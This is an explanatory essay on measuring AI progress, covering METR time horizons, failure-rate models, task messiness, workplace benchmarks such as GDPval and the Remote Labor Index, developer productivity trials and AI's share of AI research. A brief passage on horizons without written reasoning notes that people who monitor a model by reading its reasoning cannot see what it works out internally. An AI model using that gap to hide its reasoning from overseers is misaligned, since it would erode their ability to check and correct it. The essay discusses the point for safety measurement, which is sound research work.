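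METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

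Those figures fit the earlier trend well. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a doubling time of 3.6 months predicts about 46 hours for September, when OpenAI released Astra. The old doubling time of seven months predicts 24 hours. But the comparison combines results from two different task suites, and GPT-5's score shows how much a new suite can change a result. It also relies on METR's estimates of how long the longest tasks take, which are the least certain part of its data.

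The update also covers tasks that require judgement, on which models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two of them from MIT Technology Review's account. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon is a poor measure of such work, because a model that can't produce a useful evaluation has no particular task length at which it starts to fail.

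METR has also tried other units. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes one called the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person produce the same improvement.

### Horizons without written reasoning

METR lets models write out as much reasoning as the token limit allows. *Think Fast*, from June 2026, estimates horizons for models that have to answer without any written reasoning. This separates what a model can work out internally from what it gains by writing out its reasoning. The estimates are also useful for safety, because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning can't see what it works out internally.

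Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an earlier estimate of this kind in December 2025. He required models to answer maths problems immediately. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. Maths problems and software tasks aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 3.5 minutes and almost five hours on software tasks is large enough to suggest that most of a model's horizon depends on working through a task in writing and acting step by step. It also means a single doubling time can't describe both abilities.

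### Inferring human time from model results

Timing professionals is slow and expensive, especially on tasks that take a week. BRIDGE, a method that researchers proposed in early 2026, avoids most of that work. It uses item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from models' results alone, as the ECI does for whole benchmarks. It then fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, using tasks with known human times. Anyone can then estimate the human time of a new task from models' results on it. The researchers found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure.

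The agreement is encouraging, but Nguyen and Fithian's plateau is a problem for BRIDGE. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI, we can't tell from a task's difficulty which of the two lengths it has.

The method also fails on tasks that people find much easier than models do. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 solved about 3% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which take people around five minutes each. For a model with a 90-minute horizon and a β of 0.6, METR's formula gives a 3% success rate only on tasks of nearly 500 hours, so inferring human time from that result would give three months of full-time work for a five-minute puzzle. BRIDGE can interpolate between similar tasks that METR has already timed people on, but it can't replace human timing on a new kind of task.

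### Extending the trend

Kwa considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than any model's exact horizon. The original study found that horizons doubled every six to seven months and extrapolated that they would reach a working month, 167 hours, in 2030. In January 2026 he thought the study had done well on both the doubling time and the extrapolation, but 2030 already looks too late. If Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, two more doublings would bring it to roughly a working month. It would get there around April 2027 at the November rate, and by the end of 2027 even at seven months per doubling.

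The meaning of such a horizon is less clear, because none of METR's older tasks involves going back and forth with a person. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none. METR's data isn't enough to decide between these interpretations, which could give very different dates.

The growth rate may also change. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that a system with fully general human abilities would have an infinite horizon, because it could work on a task of any length at least as well as a person could. If so, doublings have to come faster and faster at some point. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 4/0.1, or 40 months. If each takes only 2% less time, they would take 200 months, or almost 17 years.

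The first few doublings look nearly identical in these two cases. The second doubling takes 3.6 months with a 10% reduction and 3.9 months with a 2% reduction, and METR's measurements are far too noisy to detect that difference of about nine days. But Kwa notes that changing the corresponding setting in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, can move the predicted arrival of the first AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

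## The interaction structure of tasks

A time-horizon curve gives a model the same chance of success on any two tasks that take people equally long. But models near their horizon reliably pass some tasks and reliably fail others of the same length, so difficulty depends on more than length. Much of the remaining difficulty may come from a task's interaction structure, how its parts depend on each other, on the environment's responses and on other people or agents.

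### Two tasks of the same length

In 1986, the organisational psychologist Robert Wood published an influential definition of task complexity that divided it into three parts. Component complexity is the number of distinct acts a task requires and the amount of information they use. Coordinative complexity is how the acts depend on each other, such as which must come first. Dynamic complexity is how much the acts and their dependencies change during the task.

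Two different tasks can each take a skilled person two hours. In one, a programmer writes a script that merges a folder of sales files into a single table, and tests check the output. In the other, a manager prepares a product launch page with a designer and a lawyer, and the client changes the requirements after an hour.

| | Merging the sales files | Preparing the launch page |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct acts | About six: read the files, match the columns, convert the dates, merge, run the tests, fix errors | About six: write a draft, consult the designer, consult the lawyer, reconcile their answers, revise, get approval |
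| Dependence | Each step uses the output of the one before, and the tests expose mistakes at once | The layout limits the wording and the legal wording changes the layout, and some mistakes surface only when a colleague objects |
| Change over time | None | The client's new requirement undoes part of the finished work |

The tasks have the same length and about the same number of acts, but they differ in dependence and change, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

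### The half-life model

The simplest theory of how dependence makes tasks hard treats a task as a chain of steps that must all succeed. The ten-step questions that can make steady progress look like a sudden leap are an example. If mistakes are independent, doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success, so a 36% chance becomes 13%.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data. He replaced steps with minutes of human time and assumed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life:

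P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

p-horizon = h × log(p) / log(0.5)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 80% horizon is about 19 minutes, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds, and the 99.9% horizon is 5 seconds. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years.

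The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

Ord drew half-life curves over METR's results for six models and found that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some models and worse for others. His curves use one adjustable number per model and METR's use two, which favours his, though he didn't run a formal statistical comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the theory predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15. The prediction is far off for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon of 289 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 27.

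People don't fit the half-life model well either. METR's human testers succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would predict about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data mix people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant failure rate.

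### Whether the risk falls during a task

Survival analysts call the chance of failing in the next moment, for someone who hasn't failed yet, the hazard rate. Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

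If k is 1, this is the half-life model. The risk falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, changing little as models improved. The estimate for people was about 0.37.

For an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon, the two versions give very different predictions away from the one-hour mark:

| Human time | Success with constant risk (k = 1) | Success with falling risk (k = 0.6) |
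|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

With k at 0.6, the agent's 99% horizon is about 3 seconds instead of 52. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve on theoretical grounds but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. This uncertainty is a serious problem for forecasting when AI will do work that has to be reliable.

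A curve can flatten like this even if the risk is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 4 hours and the other half, which are harder, have a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks overall. If the overall risk were constant, the agent would succeed on 20% of two-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 36%, nearly all of them from the easier half. The overall risk therefore seems to fall. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

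Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. If METR's slope β is 1 or less, as it is for Opus 4.5, the same curve can come from tasks on which the risk falls, stays constant or rises. No amount of data of the same kind could tell these cases apart.

Under some strong assumptions, repeated runs can help show whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. Two runs of a one-hour task cover the first hour twice, while one run of a two-hour task covers a first hour and a second hour. If the risk is constant, passing the one-hour task twice is exactly as likely as passing the two-hour task once. If passing the one-hour task twice is more likely, the second hour must be riskier than the first.

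Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence that the risk falls for any model. For all five leading models in the older data set, the results suggested that the risk rises. In the newer data, this pattern depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when the analysis used only tasks that people had actually been timed on.

The test assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour, and METR's data can't confirm this. Longer tasks might be harder per minute from the start. Zhao is the preprint's only author and discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, so the results need independent checking. The argument that a horizon curve alone can't show falling risk is much safer, because the mixture example is enough to establish it. Settling the question would take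 experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

### Recovering from mistakes

In the chain model, a single mistake makes the whole task fail, but agents can often fix their mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 10% of steps. If it fixes none of them, it completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. If it fixes 80% of them, only 2% of steps go permanently wrong, and it completes the task 67% of the time.

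The good fit of the half-life model doesn't imply that agents recover poorly, though Ord took it as a sign that they do. An agent that corrects a fixed share of its mistakes still fails at a constant but lower rate, so the curve has the same shape with a longer half-life.

Reading what agents do is more informative. The published version of METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), sorted 31 failed runs from a version of GPT-4 and 32 from OpenAI's o1 by what went wrong. Over a third of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of o1's 32. In one run, GPT-4 Turbo misplaced a backslash in a Python file and gave up after many attempts to fix it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran into similar trouble on the same kind of task, but rewrote the file from scratch and succeeded. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning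 the task too early, though o1 may have been failing on harder tasks than GPT-4's.

An agent can recover only if it finds out that something is wrong. The same study reports that models struggled without clear feedback. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when each test of a guess carried a penalty. In the sales-file task, the tests give immediate feedback. In the launch-page task, the lawyer may not object until a day later, or until the page is public. An agent could therefore recover well on METR's tasks and poorly in an office.

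### Messiness and context

METR's study lists several ways its tasks are simpler than ordinary work. They are scored automatically and involve no other agents. Less obviously, few require careful use of a limited resource, one mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the model changes it.

To measure the effect of such differences, METR listed 16 "messiness" factors, including real-time coordination, a novel situation and a changing environment. It gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every factor present. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

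Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone predicted. Each additional point on the messiness score was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. Success rates still improved at a similar pace on cleaner and messier tasks.

If messiness lowers success without slowing its growth, a forecaster can treat it as a delay. For example, if it cuts horizons to an eighth of their length, progress on messy work runs three doublings behind, or a year at four months per doubling. But the data can't support this for work as messy as research. Extending the penalty of 8 percentage points per point of messiness from a score of 3 to a score of 12 would subtract 72 percentage points, which is more than most models' success rates, so the relationship must change somewhere beyond the tasks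 METR tested. The score also weights every factor equally, though coordinating with other people in real time may matter far more than whether a task came from a real workplace.

A task's measured length depends on how well the person doing it knows the project. METR compared how long maintainers and outside contractors took on five real issues from one of its own code repositories. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, a difference of four doublings, or 16 months of progress at four months per doubling.

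GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 succeeded about as often as METR's curves predicted from the contractors' times, but less often than the curves predicted from the maintainers' times. The easiest issue for the maintainers required short comments in ten files. It took them under five minutes, but the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts at it.

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, a blog post, argues that METR is therefore making the wrong comparison. Most software development depends on knowledge of a project, so a forecast of when AI will take over programming jobs should compare AI with people who have that knowledge, on tasks that require it. This seems right for forecasts about jobs, although a developer could narrow the gap between the AI and those people by giving the AI better documentation of the project.

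Email shows how much context a short task can require. Epoch AI asked in 2025 why people still wrote their own emails when models could supposedly do hour-long tasks. A model can write a fluent reply to a job offer in seconds, but it doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job. A follow-up to an in-person conversation depends on what people said, which no one recorded. Giving a model this information would take new infrastructure, and people would have to accept much more recording of their lives.

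### Tracking several features at once

A 2026 proposal recommends that forecasters track several features of each task, not just its duration. Under the proposal, a useful feature should be measurable before AI can do the task, have values people can interpret, follow a stable trend, and account for most of what makes tasks hard. The time a task takes humans does well on the first three requirements but may fail the last, because a vague two-hour problem may be harder for a model than a tidy one. Test builders prefer tidy problems because they are easier to score, so the resulting time horizons could overstate the length of real tasks that models can do.

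The suggested features are the task's labour cost, how long similar work takes in practice, what someone would pay for the result, and how much information a person has to give an AI when they do the task together. A forecaster could check which features predict failure and look for new ones where the predictions go wrong.

A plausible predictor of task difficulty can turn out to be nearly useless. In SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price a client paid for a job had surprisingly little to do with how hard it was for models. A forecast of when AI will manage a $1,000 job would therefore have little basis.

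The proposal's preferred headline figure is the combined cost of human and AI labour. This measure would let testers use AI tools as they normally do, which matters because timing people without AI is becoming difficult as few want to work that way. It would also cover jobs that several people share. The main drawback is that AI labour of a given quality keeps getting cheaper, so the cost of a task falls even if the task doesn't change. Researchers could price a separate set of tasks for each period, but they would then have to link the sets, as the ECI links benchmarks.

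A list of features is also harder to use than a single number. Most people have a rough idea of how many jobs take a week, but not of how many have a given combination of eight features. The proposal includes no data on whether its features would improve a forecast.

### Thousands of workplace tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test outside software of how AI success depends on task length. It comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, and tests whether AI progress comes in "crashing waves", with sudden leaps on tasks of a certain length, or as a "rising tide" that improves performance at all lengths together.

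The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, about 63% of the total. GPT-5 then turned each of these tasks into short, self-contained scenarios. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios.

For each scenario, five of 41 models each wrote a response of up to 700 words. The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that the scenario was realistic, estimated how long the work would take, and rated all five responses without being told that AI had written them. The 60,845 ratings ran from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the response without edits.

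On average, 60% of responses reached that standard. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The chance of an acceptable response fell only slowly as tasks got longer:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)))

The unit has to be minutes, because the formula then gives 60% for the median task of 2.75 hours, which is in line with the average acceptance rate. If the unit were hours, the formula would give 71%.

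A tenfold increase in task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.76, which lowers a 60% success rate to about 53.4%. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and found a slope of 1.08 instead of 0.27. With that slope, a tenfold increase would lower 60% to 34%.

The formula can also be solved for horizons. At 50% success, the expression in the inner brackets is zero:

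log₁₀(minutes) = 1.02 / 0.27 = 3.78

This is about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. At 80% success, the expression equals the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39:

log₁₀(minutes) = (1.02 − 1.39) / 0.27 = −1.36

This is 0.044 minutes, so the same models have a 50% horizon of two and a half working weeks and an 80% horizon of about 3 seconds. Both figures are correct solutions of the formula, but neither sensibly describes what the models can do. Ninety percent of the tasks take 25 hours or less, and only about 1% take less than six minutes, so the 50% figure is near the edge of the data and the 80% figure is far outside it.

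On a curve this flat, a small change in success rate also moves the horizon a long way. If the success rate rises by 2.5 percentage points around the 50% mark, the 50% horizon goes from 100 hours to about 235. With the slope from METR's data, the same improvement would raise it to only 124 hours.

Mertens and colleagues found that the leading models' success rate on 1.5-hour office tasks rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They also found that the length of task these models could do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Looking only at doubling times would give the misleading impression that AI was improving faster at office work than at METR's software tasks. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to track the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Forecasters should do the same where task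 length hardly affects success.

Newer models outperformed older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which is consistent with a rising tide. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. If the trend continued, the leading models would produce acceptable responses to 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. The researchers call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The trend also includes no models released after August 2025.

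### Why the curve is so flat

Mertens and colleagues suggest an explanation based on interaction structure, in which a model can complete a certain number of dependent steps before it makes a fatal mistake. The slope then reflects how quickly the number of dependent steps in a task grows with the task's length. An eight-hour task made of eight separate one-hour summaries has hardly any more dependence than a single summary, while a task in which every hour builds on the last has eight times as much. But Mertens and colleagues inferred the dependence from the slope and didn't count the steps in any task, so the slope can't also serve as evidence for the theory.

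The design of the study could explain much of the flatness. Every scenario supplies the information a worker would normally have to find, and the model answers once, in text, without opening files, running programs or asking colleagues questions. A worker who reports that a task takes three days may be counting meetings and waiting for data, while the model does only the final write-up. Long tasks would then look easier than they are. The effect of the 700-word limit is less certain. Most responses were well below it, but nobody can deliver three days of engineering work in 700 words, so the raters may have been judging a summary.

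The success measure is also more subjective than METR's. METR runs a program that checks whether the result works, while these raters judged whether a manager would accept it, so a confident answer with a hidden error could pass. Random judgements would also flatten the curve, but not nearly enough to explain the whole difference. If 30% of the ratings were coin flips, every difference in success would shrink by 30%, but the two slopes differ by a factor of four.

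The human times are the raters' own estimates, and most raters gave them after reading the models' responses. To test whether random errors in these estimates could have hidden a steep curve, Mertens and colleagues assumed that the true slope was METR's 1.08 and added errors to the task lengths in their own data. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the typical error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large. This test addresses random error well, but not a consistent bias such as counting work that the model never had to do.

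Subject matter doesn't explain the gap, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was only 0.29. The format of the tasks is a likelier cause. The study is good evidence that models can write acceptable answers to workplace problems of many sizes when someone has already gathered the facts, but much weaker evidence that they could carry out a week-long project.

### How horizons vary by domain

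The slopes in the MIT study varied widely between occupations. For personal care and service work, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by 9.7 percentage points from 60%. In about half of the 22 occupational groups, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, partly because some groups had few ratings. Legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%, and no detectable slope. Its 50% horizon is practically meaningless, since a model slightly below 50% at every length has a horizon of zero and one slightly above has an infinite horizon.

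In July 2025, METR used existing benchmarks to examine horizons in other domains, such as mathematics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons grew roughly exponentially in most domains, but their lengths differed by more than a factor of 100. Growth rates also differed, and progress was much slower in self-driving than in software. A forecast for one kind of work therefore needs a trend measured on that kind of work.

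Epoch AI describes an example in which the economist Tamay Besiroglu used chess to show how badly a trend from the wrong domain can mislead. Someone who measured AI progress by chess in the early 1990s could have concluded that computers had time horizons of hours or days. The same method would give today's chess programs horizons of decades. These figures mean little because the conversion from chess ratings to human time is speculative, but no conversion would have made chess a good guide to office work. A chess program faces an opponent, but the rules never change and both players can see the whole board.

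Modern systems have shown similar contrasts. When Epoch AI wrote in spring 2025, the best system completed just over 40% of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. People completed about 73%, with a median time under two minutes. Yet models could already find facts in texts that would take a person days to read.

### Tests with other agents and people

A few benchmarks include the interaction that METR's suite leaves out. In TheAgentCompany, from 2024, a model works in a simulated software firm and has to message colleagues, played by other language models, to get information. The best system at launch completed about a quarter of the tasks. In τ-bench, from the same year, a model handles customer service requests while following company rules, and another language model plays the customer. GPT-4o solved fewer than half the tasks, and it succeeded on all eight attempts for fewer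 than a quarter of the shopping tasks. Newer models do far better, but the early low scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from the interaction.

A follow-up, τ²-bench, isolated that effect in 2025 by giving models two versions of phone-support problems. In one version the model could make every change itself, while in the other it had to talk a simulated customer through some of the steps. Success fell by roughly 20 points when the customer was involved, although the technical problem was the same. Forecasters need comparisons like this, which change one part of the interaction structure and keep the rest fixed. However, the simulated customer may be more patient than a real one, or confused in different ways.

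Researchers haven't agreed on a scale for interaction structure. Wood's counts depend on how finely someone divides the work, since "fix the dates" could be one act or ten. METR's messiness score comes closest to what a forecaster could use. People can assign it before any model attempts a task, and it predicted failures that task length didn't. But it combines dependence, feedback and the involvement of other people with unrelated factors, and METR has tested it only on the lower half of its range. Before forecasters could extrapolate from it, researchers would have to show that different raters give a task the same score, and collect enough tasks in the upper half to measure how quickly models are improving there.

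## Economic measures

Economic measures record the changes AI causes in money or hours, whereas a forecaster using a measure of ability must work out what a more capable system would change. Many forecasts are already about money or hours. For example, a forecast that AI will halve the cost of making software has a threshold in dollars, so it needs no conversion from ECI points or task lengths. Money and hours also have true zeros, which the ECI lacks. Some people therefore regard economic indicators as the least bad summary of AI progress.

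### Tests built from paid work

Two benchmarks measure AI's ability to do work that people are paid for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each of the nine sectors that contribute over 5% of US GDP apiece. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie.

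*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on real freelance projects, most of them bought from people who had already completed them for clients on the platform Upwork. The AI receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

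The two benchmarks give very different impressions of the same generation of models. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared them for Epoch AI:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Text and office files | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
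| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The type of output probably explains most of the gap. Models are much better at text than at producing and checking images, video and 3D models, and the Remote Labor Index favours projects that evaluators can inspect visually. The available software is also a handicap. The benchmark's Linux desktop can't run Photoshop, for example, so models have to use a less capable substitute.

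Brand and Burnham also cite the longer time people need for the tasks, but this looks like a weaker explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models' success rate on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as tasks take people longer. Models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The index therefore can't be used to calculate a sensible time horizon. Mertens and colleagues found much the same for office tasks.

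GDPval's headline score can be misleading because it counts ties as successes. If experts call 14% of comparisons ties, an AI exactly as good as the professionals would win 43% and score 57%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. Their headline scores, 74% and 71%, differ by only 3 points, although their win rates differ by 10. Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* lists a top score of 79.9% on the 220 public tasks, but this comes from a separate evaluation, so combining it with OpenAI's figures wouldn't give a reliable trend.

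The best score on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has risen much faster. Claude Fable 5 scores 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. That is about 38 of the 240 projects, compared with 6 for the best system at launch. Treating the projects as a random sample gives a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 21% for Fable 5's score, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

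Part of the sixfold rise comes from changes in the test settings. The first systems had one hour per project and a budget of $30. The newest ones had up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI criticised their work so that they could revise it. The first systems' scores probably understated what their models could do, so the rise overestimates how much the models themselves improved.

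### Counting dollars instead of projects

The automation rate gives a $10,000 project the same weight as a $50 one, so Mazeika and colleagues also add up the value of the completed projects. Manus, the best agent at launch, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because most of the projects it completed were low-priced.

"Autoflation" is the percentage fall in the cost of a bundle of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest method that works for each one. Suppose a bundle has a $500 project and a $200 project, and an AI can complete only the second, for $20. The cost drops from $700 to $520, so autoflation is about 26%. This comes close to what an employer would want to know, but it assumes that the buyer already knows which projects the AI will get right.

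Measuring the automation rate with human evaluators is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace them. It was calibrated on older models, for which it gave about the right rate, but for GPT-5.5 it gave 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to depict was crude and untextured. A judge that doesn't open the 3D file will miss this. The AI judge still ranked the models nearly correctly, so it could help compare models, but not forecast when AI will automate half the projects.

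The human evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly all of the work failed. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex.

Neither benchmark measures whether AI can automate whole jobs. Both supply the necessary information in advance and exclude work that requires talking to a client or colleague. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* reports that GDPval, the broadest of the benchmarks compared, covers 47.8% of work activities and 58.5% of skills. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs more than replace them, with people spending more of their time delegating and checking work.

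### Developer productivity

Checking takes time, so a capable AI can make someone slower. In one of the scenarios that Patwardhan and colleagues consider, a professional tries the AI once, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. Ignoring the time the AI takes, this gives:

expected time = review time + (1 − chance of acceptable work) × time to do the task unaided

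If a task takes a professional 7 hours and reviewing an AI's attempt takes one hour, an AI with a 74% chance of success cuts the expected time to 2.8 hours. With a 10% chance, the expected time is 7.3 hours, which is longer than doing the task without AI. The break-even chance is one in seven. If an expert could do the task in 20 minutes and needs 10 minutes to review the AI's attempt, the break-even chance rises to one in two.

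METR's first randomised trial of how AI affects developer productivity, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20%.

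The trial is strong evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025, and a reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. It is weak evidence about beginners or 2026 models. METR's follow-up had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. If the people who benefit most refuse to take part, or withhold the tasks AI would help with most, a trial underestimates the benefit. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, reports that METR itself called the results for newly recruited developers "very weak evidence". METR thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it could no longer measure by how much with this design.

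Records of developers' output avoid the problem of recruitment, but they give different estimates of how much AI helps. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A forecaster could estimate a gain of 2.8 times, 1.3 times or nothing, depending on whether they counted coding activity, releases or downloads. *Vibe Coding* also describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster.

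Activity is the easiest of these measures to count, but it is the worst guide to the others. Releases are a better guide, although the amount each release contains can change over time. Downloads depend on how much software people want, so flat downloads don't prove that the extra work was worthless.

### AI's share of AI research

Forecasters pay special attention to AI research because AI that speeds it up could make everything else they forecast happen sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this speedup and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

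Anthropic has since published an index of how much of its research Claude does. Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which makes it practical to rate a large amount of work. But the models may share the company's blind spots, and switching to a new rating model could change the trend even if the work stayed the same. Outsiders would need a sample of the work and independent ratings to check the results.

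AI's share of work can also rise because the total amount of work grows. Suppose people lead all 100 of a laboratory's projects, and AI makes it easy to run another 35 small experiments that nobody would have bothered with. If AI leads those 35, it now leads 26% of the projects without having taken over any of the original ones.

Anthropic has also reported that it hasn't seen a sustained doubling in the speed of its research. This is compatible with the 26% figure. If AI did a quarter of the original work instantly and the rest took as long as before, with nothing done in parallel, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast:

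speed-up = 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. Even if half the work took no time at all, the whole process would only be twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this effect at Anthropic, where human review of the code has become the bottleneck. The share of code that Claude writes is therefore a particularly poor proxy for research speed. A laboratory could raise that share from 80% to 99% and barely speed up its research if its researchers are waiting for reviews or for chips to run experiments on.

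Research speed is more useful for forecasting than an index of how research work is divided between people and AI. But AI's effect on speed is hard to isolate, because nobody can observe how fast the same laboratory would have gone without AI, and the laboratory's spending on staff and chips changes at the same time. The index is worth publishing because it is easier to produce every month, but that does not make it a measure of acceleration.

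### Revenue and uplift

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts partly on revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is the speed of work with AI divided by the speed without it. With an uplift of 1.5, a team finishes in six months what would take nine months without AI.

A forecast based on uplift is very sensitive to today's value. Suppose the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles every year and the threshold is an uplift of 10. If uplift is 1.5 today, the gain has to grow from 0.5 to 9, which takes 4.2 years. If uplift is 1.1 today, it takes 6.5 years. Developers in METR's trial were mistaken about whether their uplift was above or below 1, so a survey of researchers can't establish which starting value is right.

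Revenue is much easier to measure, at least for companies that publish accounts. It also shows that customers found something worth paying for, which a benchmark can't. But it's hard to choose the revenue threshold that corresponds to a given capability. A forecaster who wants to know when AI could do all the work of GDPval's 44 occupations might use their $3 trillion in wages as the threshold. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue that triples every year would reach it in 3.7 years. But AI might cost far less than people do. If it did $600 of work for $50, doing all the work would bring in only $250 billion, which the company would reach in about 18 months.

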